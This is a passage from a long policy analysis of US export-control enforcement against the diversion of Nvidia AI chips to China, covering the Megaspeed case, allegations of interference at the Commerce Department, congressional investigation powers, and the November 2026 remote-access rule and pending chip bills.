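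BIS has few officers for the number of chips they must track. Megaspeed, one customer of one chipmaker, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. If BIS had moved all 12 of its officers to Southeast Asia and given them no other work, each would have had to account for about 11,300 of Megaspeed's chips. With 25 officers, each would still have had about 5,400. The actual burden per officer is much heavier because these officers cover every controlled product in every region.

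The task is less hopeless than the ratio makes it look. Nvidia's data-centre chips usually sit in servers of eight or racks of 72, so 5,400 of them would fill about 75 of those racks, which one officer could count fairly quickly if they were all in one building. The harder tasks are finding the buildings, getting in, and returning later to check whether the chips are still there.

BIS calls such a visit an end-use check, and one made after the goods arrive is a post-shipment verification. More visits would catch more diversion, but a determined smuggler can defeat one, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly tried to do with dummy servers. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) looked at whether BIS made its post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong on time, and whether it then took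 the required steps against potential violators. The second question is valuable because it distinguishes an inability to inspect from a failure to act on what inspections find. The same audit is needed for Malaysia, Singapore and the other countries through which most of the alleged diversion ran.

A shortage of staff explains Megaspeed's early growth better than it explains what happened later. BIS found the staff to investigate the company and to inspect it in June 2025, so a lack of inspectors does not account for the 17 months the government then took to blacklist it.

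### The allegations against Commerce's leaders

On 3 December 2026, the day Jensen Huang testified in the Senate, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others had stalled dozens of investigations during 2025 into the alleged transfer of Nvidia chips to China. Investigators grew so frustrated that they began taking cases to the FBI, although Commerce normally investigates export violations.

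CBS relied on four unnamed people familiar with the department's enforcement arm. Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026), which retells the report at length, shows how heavily it depends on each of them. One source said that "50 or 60 investigations" were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Huang and general counsel Tim Teter. A Commerce official said that cases on some high-volume exporters "just went away". A former law enforcement official said that the Supermicro investigation began at Commerce before the FBI joined it, and that "you don't normally bring a partner in unless you are really stopped up".

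Lutnick's spokesman called the allegation that he interfered in cases "completely false", and Nvidia did not respond to CBS.

Four sources who agree are worth taking seriously, but former officials may have grievances, and people who worked together may be repeating a story they all heard at the office. An earlier report, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department* (2026), quoted former officials who described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick. A disorganised department can let cases lapse without anyone intending to protect a company. Even if the cases stopped after the meetings with Nvidia, the company may have given officials good reasons to drop some of them.

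Other news organisations have reported more specific events, which are easier to check. According to Raw Story's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Teter called Kessler in the summer of 2025 to ask whether BIS had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang, the Megaspeed executive. In the following weeks, BIS staff reportedly had to send every request about Nvidia through Kessler. If that instruction existed, dozens of people would have received it, probably in writing.

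Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of a second contact. In August 2025 Teter emailed the agents investigating Megaspeed, asked about the case and said that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Companies often talk to agents about cases that involve them, but these agents were alarmed that Nvidia had invoked their boss. Some officials thought that Kessler's dealings with the company might have tainted the investigation, and the case soon moved to the Justice Department.

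This episode is weaker evidence of obstruction than it first appears. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline compiled from news reports and official documents, adds that the agents declined to meet Nvidia. When they forwarded the emails, Kessler told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request, as prosecutors often ask, to keep a civil inquiry from complicating a criminal one. The government's investigation therefore continued under the Justice Department. It may not have moved quickly, since Singapore says it asked for American help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance".

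The joint statement that the Department of Justice (2026) published with Commerce on 17 November does not mention Teter's email. According to the statement, the Justice Department took the lead after the June inspection. The statement came out before the December CBS story, so it does not answer it. It credits Lutnick's department with "excellent work" and reports that, under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations and Commerce's fines across all export cases have risen eighteenfold over the Biden administration's.

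Both numbers are compatible with the CBS account. The six successful investigations presumably include the Supermicro prosecution, which investigators reportedly had to take to the FBI, and 50 others could still have stalled. The fines may count against the department's defence, because a bureau that collects record penalties in other cases cannot easily blame a lack of staff for what happened to Nvidia's. The strength of this argument depends on how many cases produced the money, since one large settlement can make up most of a year's total.

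Lutnick also publicly argued for more enforcement. He told Congress in April 2026 that additional agents would bring in far more in fines than they cost (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). This makes it unlikely that he opposed export enforcement in general, but he could still have shielded one very important company.

Investigators could use BIS's case files to settle the matter without judging anyone's motives. They could list every case that BIS had open in January 2025 and compare those involving Nvidia chips with those involving other goods. The same agents worked on both under the same budget. If all the cases slowed down, BIS was probably short of people or badly managed. If only the Nvidia cases stopped, and their files show subpoenas or interviews waiting for a superior's approval, the CBS sources are probably right. The comparison should also account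 for how strong the evidence was at the time, because some of the 50 or 60 cases may have been too weak to pursue.

### A rule that officials stopped enforcing

The best-documented decision not to act is one that BIS announced in a press release. It concerns chips that a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, produces for Chinese firms without knowing who those firms are.

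Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US sanctions, used an intermediary called Sophgo to order chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. TSMC may have made millions of them before anyone discovered the true customer. BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due-diligence rule, which requires a foundry to presume that any advanced chip it exports needs a licence. The foundry can overcome that presumption by completing specified checks on the customer and the product, so a shell company can no longer get chips simply by describing them as harmless.

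But a presumption that a chip is advanced matters only where advanced chips need a licence. The AI diffusion rule required one worldwide until May 2025, when the administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Senator Elizabeth Warren described the consequence in a letter to Kessler, summarised in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). If a foundry sends advanced chips to a little-known designer in a third country and nobody enforces a licence requirement there, the foundry risks little by skipping the checks. The designer can then pass the chips to Huawei. A sale to a company headquartered in China still needs a licence, but a front company can hide its links to China.

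John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, raised the same problem in August 2026, when he asked the government to enforce the foundry rule and complained that the 2025 announcement had left its status ambiguous. The May 2025 press release concerned the diffusion rule, so Warren's version is more accurate than Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, which says the administration announced that it would not enforce the foundry rule. The administration may well have damaged the foundry rule by accident, and Warren herself says it did so "inadvertently".

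Officials can't claim they have been unaware of the problem since then. Warren wrote in July 2026 that outside experts had raised it, that Kessler had not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement, and that the promised replacement rule had still not appeared. The law had not changed either. The Congressional Record (2026) reproduces a GAO decision of 12 May 2026 on whether the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, applied to Commerce's announcement. The law firm Pillsbury reads the decision as distinguishing ordinary discretion over individual cases from a blanket policy that in effect suspends a regulation. The firm advised companies that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect. Exporters were therefore still formally bound by a rule that the enforcing agency had disowned.

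Nobody has shown how many chips got through as a result. Warren cites only reporting that the loophole "may be allowing an unknown number" of them to reach Beijing, and the millions of Huawei chips predate the rule. The foundries' order books since May 2025 would show whether unfamiliar designers in third countries began ordering large volumes. If they did, enforcing the existing requirement would be faster than hiring agents or passing a law.

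### What sellers knew

A company that exports a controlled chip without the required licence can owe a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake. To send someone to prison, prosecutors must prove that the person broke the law wilfully. Nvidia often sells chips to server makers rather than exporting them itself. A case against such a supplier usually depends on what it knew, because the export regulations forbid anyone to sell or service an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

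Under the regulations, knowing a fact includes both being certain of it and being aware of a high probability that it is true. Investigators can infer that awareness if people consciously disregarded facts they knew or deliberately avoided finding out more. A salesman who suspects that a buyer is a front and deliberately avoids asking may therefore legally "know" that it is one.

BIS's guidance tells sellers to look for red flags, meaning circumstances that suggest, but don't prove, an unlawful destination or use. Examples are a customer with little business background, an order that doesn't fit the buyer's line of work, and a freight company named as the final destination. The seller must then make inquiries and, if the answers don't resolve the doubt, hold the shipment or ask BIS. The guidance also warns against "self-blinding", or avoiding bad information, as senators point out in a letter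 to Commerce published by the Senate Banking Committee. Self-blinding does not protect a company and would count against it in an enforcement case.

Megaspeed's change of ownership just after BIS tightened the rules was a red flag, as was its lack of customers and experience when Nvidia certified it. International Business Times' *Commerce Investigators Sent Nvidia Cases to FBI After Being Thwarted Within Department* (2026) reports that sales to Megaspeed would have been legal at the time. That is true only if Megaspeed was not run from China and the seller did not know of any planned diversion, and both points are in dispute.

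Nvidia says it complied with the law, and some of its conduct supports that. It put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list about a month after BIS asked for records. It also counted chips at Megaspeed's sites, which a seller trying to stay ignorant would be unlikely to do.

Nvidia's critics focus on its earlier statements. Huang had publicly dismissed the idea of diversion and said of Nvidia's customers that "they monitor themselves very carefully", according to Nellis, a Reuters reporter. Self-monitoring works poorly when the buyer is a front company, which will report that all is well. Senators Warren and Jim Banks, a Republican, replied that press reports available at the time contradicted Huang. They asked Lutnick to determine whether Nvidia's assurances to officials and the public were materially false or misleading. A misleading public statement may help to show what the company knew, though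 it isn't itself an export violation. Deceiving federal officials can be a separate offence.

The senators also argue in their letter that a company that could not stop the diversion of chips bound for Southeast Asia is very unlikely to meet the conditions for selling directly to China. This goes a little far, because Nvidia can question its direct customers more closely than it can follow a server through three resellers. Still, it is fair to ask why Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed, a certified partner it dealt with directly, did not lead it to stop selling to the company until BIS asked for records.

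Nvidia's internal files should show what the company knew about Megaspeed and when. Megaspeed's partner application would show what it disclosed about its owners. Messages between the compliance and sales teams would show whether anyone raised a concern and, if so, who overruled it. Huang says he probably became aware of possible smuggling in 2025. If the files show that staff had specific warnings about Megaspeed before then, Nvidia would have to explain every sale after those warnings that it knew was headed to Megaspeed, including sales through server makers.

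## Conducting a congressional investigation

BIS and the companies hold the files that would show why Nvidia cases stalled at the bureau and what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed. Any member of Congress can ask for these files, but compelling their release generally takes a subpoena, which the minority cannot issue without help from the majority. However, the Export Control Reform Act gives the minority an unusual right to some of the most useful records.

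| Step | Who can use it | If the recipient refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for records | Any member | No penalty for refusing |
| Request under the Export Control Reform Act | Chairman or ranking minority member of a responsible committee | A lawsuit that might fail |
| Transcribed interview | The majority arranges it, and the minority usually takes part | The majority can issue a subpoena |
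| Subpoena | The chairman or a committee vote, depending on the committee's rules | Contempt or a lawsuit |
| Public hearing | The majority calls it, and the minority can call some witnesses | The majority can issue a subpoena |
| Referral to prosecutors or an inspector general | Any member | They may decline to act |

### Requests for records

An investigation usually starts with a letter asking an agency or company to preserve documents and then produce them. The recipient doesn't have to comply, but destroying records to obstruct a committee's inquiry is a crime, so it helps to send the letter early. Records could be lost in this case because Jensen Huang routinely deletes his messages, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

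Democrats, still in the minority, first wrote to Commerce, the State Department and the White House on 11 November 2026, asking them to preserve records and to confirm within a week that they had told their staff to do so (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The request covered the August 2025 correspondence between Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler. It also covered records of inventory checks at sites in Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, which could help explain the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed.

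A day later, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees opened an inquiry into the 25% charge on H200 sales to China. In their letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), they describe how the government routes Nvidia's Taiwan-made chips through the United States to collect a tariff before sending them on to China. They also allege that Commerce approved sales to Chinese front companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses.

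Republicans sent similar demands. On 1 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told the Commerce Department to retain its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed. He also ordered Nvidia to preserve its own records by 10 December, including internal export-control reviews and communications with the Justice Department (Williams and Cirrone, 2026, *Sen Tim Scott orders Nvidia to preserve records in China chip investigation*).

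Senator Warren had used a stronger power in July, when she wrote to Kessler requesting documents on the foundry loophole. The Export Control Reform Act entitles the committees responsible for export controls to "any information obtained at any time" under the export regulations, and either the chairman or the ranking minority member can request it, as the Senate Banking Committee noted in announcing her letter.

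The right covers much more than licence applications. The Act's enforcement section, published by GovInfo, lets the Commerce Secretary "require, inspect, and obtain books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to the controls. The committees should therefore be able to see whatever Nvidia gave BIS when the bureau asked for its Megaspeed records in May 2025, as well as the facts that BIS agents gathered on site in Singapore that June.

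It is less clear that the provision covers what officials wrote to each other, so a committee would probably need a subpoena to get emails about halting a case. A committee also can't publish confidential company information unless the full committee decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released such data in October 2021. The data showed that in about six months BIS had approved licences worth $61 billion for suppliers to Huawei and almost $42 billion for suppliers to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. Both Huawei and SMIC were on the Entity List.

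The Act sets no penalty if Commerce ignores a request. A ranking member could sue but would first have to persuade a court that she has the right to. The same difficulty arises under a 1928 law that lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, demand information from an agency. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that members could sue under the law, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case.

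### The interviews of Huang and Teter

In a transcribed interview, lawmakers or their staff question a witness in private, often for a whole day, while a stenographer records the answers. The interview is voluntary, but if the witness refuses, the committee can subpoena him for a deposition. Lying to the committee is a crime in either setting, even if the witness is not under oath.

Huang gave a transcribed interview under oath on 1 December to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP. Minority leaders also took part, according to the Select Committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue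 they brought in, what checks Nvidia had made on the company or why it stopped supplying Megaspeed. The committee complains that he had 27 days to prepare.

He said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times over 11 hours, according to the committee's count, or about once every two and a half minutes. The count is a crude measure, because questioners repeat themselves and no chief executive remembers every customer's orders. Still, one might have expected him to know why his company dropped a customer that had bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips.

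Huang repeatedly said that Teter was responsible for export compliance, customer checks and dealings with the government. That made Teter the more useful witness, and the same House committees questioned him the next day. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reports an account of Teter's testimony from Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. According to Kim, Teter said that Commerce had given him direct access to shape export rules before it issued them, and that he had shared drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, which created TikTok.

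Agencies often consult companies on technical rules. Showing drafts to the buyers the rules are meant to restrict is much harder to defend, because it would give them time to stock up or restructure. Kim sits in the Senate and the interview took place in the House, so the transcript is a better source than Kim for what Teter said and which drafts he meant. The two House chairmen published it on 7 December (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

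### The Senate hearing

Public hearings suit this kind of questioning less well, because each senator usually gets only a few minutes. The Senate Banking Committee heard from Huang for about three hours on 3 December. When Scott asked about smuggling, Huang admitted that it was happening. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked Huang why he supported selling some chips to China. He replied that older American products should be able to compete there if the government allowed it.

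Kim asked how Nvidia oversees companies that rent out its chips, possibly to customers linked to China's military. According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang answered, "That's precisely one of the challenges, because obviously they're not my customers." He said that Nvidia had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips, but that some customers and countries might not accept it.

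Huang's most useful answers were about dates. He said he first learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to NPR. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed only in June 2025.

These answers are in tension with Huang's 2025 statement, not made under oath, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He may have thought the suspicion baseless, since an investigation is not proof. But according to the Democrats' letter of 11 November, Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips since June 2024. If Huang learned of the investigation early that year, almost all of those sales came afterwards. The chips that Megaspeed would not show could also be among the 50,000 that Nvidia never counted.

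Huang said that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had never supplied controlled chips to a buyer that it "believed was diverting or would divert" them. The export regulations define knowledge more broadly than belief, so his statement could be true even if Nvidia broke the law.

He did not give a number of chips, and he said Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates "through media reports, just as you are". Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say", and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors. Scott and Warren said they were open to the subpoenas.

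### Getting Lutnick to testify

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been harder to get to testify. Scott wrote to him and Huang on 12 November asking both to appear (Raw Story, *MAGA senator takes aim at Trump cabinet official*, 2026). Lutnick agreed, then backed out on 1 December (Bragg, *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony*, 2026). Scott called this "troubling and potentially telling" in a post on X, said he was prepared to compel Lutnick to testify, and also summoned Kessler.

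A day later Lutnick agreed to appear on 17 December. *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the session as a sworn, transcribed interview, but by 3 December Lotz and Pantazi were reporting a public hearing. That day the committee approved a subpoena in advance, without audible objection, on a motion from Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. If Lutnick fails to appear, Scott can issue it without another vote. The threat is probably more effective than the subpoena itself would be, since Lutnick's own party controls the committee and he can't easily dismiss its demand as partisan.

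Senators want Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain why his department took so long to blacklist Megaspeed and whether Nvidia influenced the investigators. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reported on 8 December that some lawmakers had raised the possibility of taking away his authority over export controls, withholding money from his department or removing him. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" at Commerce. The White House says the president has complete confidence in Lutnick.

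Senators could ask him under oath whether he ever discussed a named investigation with Nvidia, who approved the reported instruction to send every Nvidia request through Kessler, and when he first saw a recommendation to blacklist Megaspeed. These facts matter more than his views on the affair, and senators can check his answers against Commerce's records.

### Referrals

A committee that finds evidence of a crime can refer it to the Justice Department. The referral has no legal force, and prosecutors are already investigating the smuggling. A referral would be more useful where Congress has evidence that prosecutors lack, such as a false statement in testimony. But a witness who answers "I do not recall" is hard to prosecute for perjury, because prosecutors would have to prove that the witness did remember.

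The Commerce Department's inspector general is better placed to investigate the allegation, reported by CBS News, that cases "died inside Commerce". The inspector general can read internal case files without first negotiating for access, and can interview the department's staff. Any member of Congress, including one in the minority, can ask for a review, but the inspector general decides whether to do it. The drawback is that a thorough review often takes a year or more.

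### The legal limits

A congressional investigation must serve a legislative purpose, meaning it must concern something on which Congress could pass a law. In the leading case, *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), a Senate committee investigated why the Justice Department under Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute wrongdoers. It subpoenaed his brother, an Ohio banker, who refused to appear. The Supreme Court sided with the Senate because Congress can legislate on how a department does its work. An inquiry into BIS's handling of smuggling cases easily meets this requirement for the same reason.

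The purpose of an investigation also limits what Congress can ask. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957) the Court threw out the contempt conviction of a union organiser who had refused to name former Communists, because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to its subject. The Court wrote that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure". Questions about Alice Huang are relevant to whether Chinese intelligence reached Nvidia. House members also asked whether Huang had other affairs, but that is relevant only if it bears on blackmail or his security clearance.

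*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) adds protection for a president's personal papers. Courts must consider, among other things, whether Congress could reasonably get the information elsewhere and whether the subpoena is broader than necessary. This could matter because Huang testified that President Trump called him twice during his brief absence as chief executive, and Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, has questioned the president's part in Huang's return. A committee would do better to start with Nvidia's directors, who can describe what the government told them.

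Executive privilege protects some communications with the president and, less strongly, officials' internal deliberations. Lutnick could cite it to avoid describing what Trump told him about chip sales. It would be a weak ground for withholding inspection reports or shipping data, because these contain facts rather than advice.

Even a weak objection to a subpoena can delay testimony for a whole Congress. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021. Congress can hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and normally declines when the president has claimed executive privilege. The statute that lets the Senate sue to enforce its subpoenas does not cover officials who refuse on the government's behalf.

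Companies have fewer defences. In 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, and a court ordered him to comply about ten months later. A company cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment to withhold its records, although individual employees can refuse to incriminate themselves. Huang says he had conversations with Teter about Megaspeed but cannot recall them in detail. Nvidia might claim attorney-client privilege over those conversations, but the claim would be weaker for Teter's compliance and lobbying work than for his legal advice.

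Some of the evidence is classified, including a memo about Huang's relationship that reportedly reached Lutnick. The intelligence committees can examine this evidence in closed session, and Kim has asked for a classified briefing for the whole Senate. The count of chips need not be delayed, because serial numbers and sales records aren't classified.

The greatest danger is that the investigation could undermine the criminal cases. If Congress compels a witness to testify by granting him immunity, prosecutors who later charge him must prove that their evidence does not derive from his testimony. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, had his convictions overturned on this ground in the early 1990s. Even without immunity, public testimony gives defendants and other witnesses a preview of the evidence. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in smuggling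 cases, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). A committee can reduce the risk by consulting prosecutors before it questions anyone close to the defendants, and by granting immunity only if the prosecutors agree.

### What an earlier investigation of BIS achieved

The Senate studied BIS at length only two years ago. After American chips turned up in Russian missiles and drones, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, then under the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, examined how they got there. It held a hearing in February 2024, questioned executives from AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments in September, and published its report on BIS that December, more than a year after its first letters to the companies.

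The subcommittee described a bureau that was short of money, used outdated technology and relied too heavily on companies to police themselves. It recommended more funding, bigger fines and regular outside reviews of chipmakers' compliance. Some of this later happened. Congress raised BIS's budget from $191 million in fiscal year 2024 to $235 million in 2026, and the number of export control officers abroad roughly doubled. It is unclear how much the report contributed, since concern about China also encouraged these increases.

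Blumenthal's party lost control of the Senate about two weeks after the report came out, so he no longer chaired the subcommittee when it was time to press for the rest. The weaknesses his staff were documenting continued to do damage, and Megaspeed was buying billions of dollars' worth of chips in the second half of 2024, while the subcommittee was finishing its work.

### Hearings, records and the plans for 2027

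Critics call hearings like Huang's a spectacle, and parts of the chip inquiry support that criticism. The House committee listed his denial of other affairs second among the highlights of his interview, ahead of his answers on Megaspeed. Warren objected in her opening statement that the main questions were not about "who Mr. Huang slept with". The questioning also did not produce the chip count McGuire wanted.

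The timing was partly to blame. Huang testified a week before Scott's deadline for Nvidia merely to preserve its records, so senators had little to show him when his memory failed. Prosecutors usually collect documents first, then interview junior staff, and question the person in charge last. Nvidia's compliance staff and the agents who worked on the Megaspeed case probably know more than Huang does about what happened.

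Still, Huang conceded under oath at the hearings that smuggling happens. The 2024 date and Megaspeed's reluctance to show its chips also give investigators specific things to look for in the files.

Defenders of the inquiry say that only compelled records can settle how many chips went to China, which is nearly right. Prosecutors can compel the same records, but they will publish only what they need for their cases. BIS can demand them too, but its own conduct is under investigation. Of the three, only Congress has both the power to collect the records and a reason to publish a total. Subpoenaing shipping records from Nvidia and its main server makers would do more to establish that total than another day of questioning Huang.

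Democrats will be able to issue that subpoena once they take control on 3 January 2027. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so any that the Republican chairmen have issued will have to be reissued. In the Senate, Warren is in line to chair the Banking Committee. The right to request export-control information would then pass to the committee's senior Republican, so neither party could keep those records from the other.

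*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects several different plans. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promises a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and Lutnick. Kim wants sworn testimony from Huang, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has said publicly that his department supported blacklisting Megaspeed but that Commerce "has the pen". Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wants to know who traded Nvidia shares before the company announced Huang's return. Some Republicans are also asking who in the government advised Nvidia's board to take Huang back.

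These may all be fair questions, but most would not help count chips. Jeffries has already accused Nvidia of "malfeasance" and Lutnick of "corrupt abuse of power". Courts seldom strike down an inquiry because of its sponsors' motives, so this creates little legal risk. But it gives Republicans such as Ricketts and Tillis a reason to withdraw their support, and that support would matter if Lutnick refused to cooperate or if the findings led to a bill that needed the president's signature.

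## Repairing enforcement by rule, budget and statute

The government has repaired part of the chip controls before the new Congress meets in January. On 19 November 2026 a new rule took effect that restricts most large-scale remote access and makes it harder to sell chips to front companies in Southeast Asia. By 9 December the House's final text of the defense bill contained three export control bills. If Congress passes them, another prohibition would not solve most of the remaining problems, such as the shortage of inspectors and officials' failure to act on what inspectors find.

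### The November rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* is an interim final rule, meaning it took effect before the public had commented on it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

One part again requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to dozens of countries that earlier rules covered, including Vietnam and the Gulf states. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers in those five countries are exempt if their ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States, though the exporter must report the sale.

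This part addresses the front-company problem. Under the new rule, Megaspeed's suppliers would have had to apply for a licence, and an official would have seen how little money Megaspeed had. The official might still have approved the sale, but there would be a record of who did so and why.

The other part covers remote access. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule mostly works around that position by controlling the hardware. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

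"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, or about 300 of the newer B200s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, its December 2024 model. 760 chips of similar speed would take about five months to do that training. Developers now train their leading models with far more computing power.

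Companies have to do most of the checking:

- Chip sellers and server makers must find out who ultimately owns the buyer and whether the data centre will serve Chinese customers above the limit.
- Data-centre operators must work out where each customer's ultimate parent is based and add up the computing power those customers use. If a site starts out serving only local firms and later crosses the limit with Chinese ones, the operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export.
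- Foundries and chip packagers must check the designer's location and parent company. Morrison Foerster report that the rule leaves them fewer ways to show that an unfamiliar designer's chip is harmless. This repairs the foundry rule that the 2025 announcement had undermined.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that, those without one "face future export restrictions". The number of applications BIS has received by then will be an early sign of whether operators take the rule seriously. A committee could ask BIS for that number in the new Congress's seventh week.

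### Routes that remain open

The limit applies to all of a site's Chinese customers together, and sites count separately unless an operator has networked them to work as one. If Chinese customers wanted to rent as many chips as Megaspeed imported, they would have to spread them over about 180 unlinked data centres for no one to need a licence, even if all the chips were H200s. Training one large model that way would be very hard, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running finished models would be less difficult, since each site can answer its own users.

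EconoTimes reported that the rule may also exempt commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopping or video app shows next, if the operator meets reporting and due-diligence conditions. The exemption would spare ordinary businesses, but the chips that rank videos can also train language models, so its effect would depend on whether anyone checks what the customer is running.

Chips inside the United States are a larger gap in the controls. Renting a server in Virginia to a Chinese company doesn't count as an export, and American affiliates of Chinese companies, such as Aivres, can still buy chips without a licence, as McGuire points out. On 12 November, a week before the rule took effect, senators asked Commerce to deal with such subsidiaries. The rule does so only indirectly, because an affiliate now needs a licence to ship its chips on to Malaysia but not to use them in California.

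Smugglers may also change their routes. The shipments C4ADS traced went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and India is not among the countries for which exporters now need a licence. The rule also does little to stop straw purchasers from falsely claiming to buy for an American customer, which was already illegal.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the announcement by BIS (2026), which now has to enforce it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called this unprecedented in their experience. It suggests that the White House could act quickly once it wanted to, and perhaps that it did not want to leave the job to Commerce. It doesn't show that BIS will enforce the rule energetically.

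### The bills before Congress

| Bill | What it would do | Sponsors and votes | In the House's final defense bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months and let Congress review other sales | House committee, 42–2 | Yes |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring | House committee, 42–0 | Yes |
| MATCH Act | Restrict chipmaking machines | Two Republican and two Democratic senators | Yes |
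| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control remote access directly | House, 369–22 | Not as a separate bill |
| Moolenaar–Gottheimer bill | Make American cloud companies identify customers | Bipartisan, introduced in June 2026 | No |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pay whistleblowers a share of fines | Bipartisan, introduced in 2025 | No |

The three bills that succeeded took most of the year to do so. In July, Beijing denounced the move to put them into the defense bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Senate Republicans had agreed to include the measures in a large amendment package, but the bill stalled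 until after the elections.

The last holdout was Tim Scott, whose Banking Committee handles export controls. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that he first signalled his support on 3 December, the day he questioned Jensen Huang. Six days later, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), in The Business Times, reported that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. Congress had not yet done so, and a similar measure was dropped from the defense bill in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

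#### The AI Overwatch Act

The U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act*, introduced in December 2025 by House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast, is meant to constrain officials who might loosen the controls. Its original text would add a licence requirement for covered chips to the Export Control Reform Act, so that BIS could not remove the requirement by rewriting a regulation.

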